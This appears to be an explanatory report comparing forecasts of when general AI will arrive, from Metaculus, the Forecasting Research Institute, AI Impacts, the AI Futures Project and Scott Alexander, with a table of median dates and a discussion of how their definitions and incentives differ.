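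*Introducing LEAP* says the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but a reader objected that this misreported the answers. The question was what share of the panel would choose each description of progress in 2030. A respondent could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and still think there was no chance that it would be the most popular answer.

In July 2026, the median forecast date for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, do well on set examinations and programming problems, and assemble a model car using a robot. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests, and its median was August 2028.

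The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AGI sooner. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts machines outperforming the best people at every cognitive task by about the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's own median estimate was 2028 at the time, and he later moved it to around 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, is more cautious. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI clever enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

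| Forecaster | 50% date | Chance by 2036 | Side of 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | About 20% | Below |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | Under 30% | Below |
| AI Impacts' researchers, "every task" | 2042 | About 37% | Above |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2034 | Over 50% | Above |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | 2032 | Over 50% | Above |
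| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | About 2030 | Over 50% | Above |

The figures for the institute's panel and for AI Impacts assume that the chance of general AI arriving is the same each year. On those figures, the institute's experts and superforecasters expect the White House's 2016 judgment to prove right and to score better than a coin flip. AI Impacts' researchers also think it will probably prove right, but they give it a 37% chance of being wrong, so they would expect it to score slightly worse than a coin flip. Alexander, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus forecasters expect general AI, as they each define it, before the 20 years are over.

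The forecasts disagree partly because they define general AI differently. A system could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and still fail the 2016 White House standard, which covers the full range of cognitive tasks, so Alexander might give a later date for that standard. The institute's requirement to beat strong professionals at everything is arguably stricter than the White House's comparison with "a person", so its panel might accept an earlier date for the White House standard. Metaculus's standard is harder to compare, because its exams are easier than most professional work but assembling its model car takes physical dexterity.

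The forecasters also differ in their track records and incentives. People choose whether to answer on Metaculus, and those who expect AGI soon may be keener to take part. Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories, who have a commercial interest in early dates. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This makes its 20% more likely to be too low than too high.

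Some researchers think AGI already exists. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. By that definition, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The sample is small, and more than half of the respondents thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.
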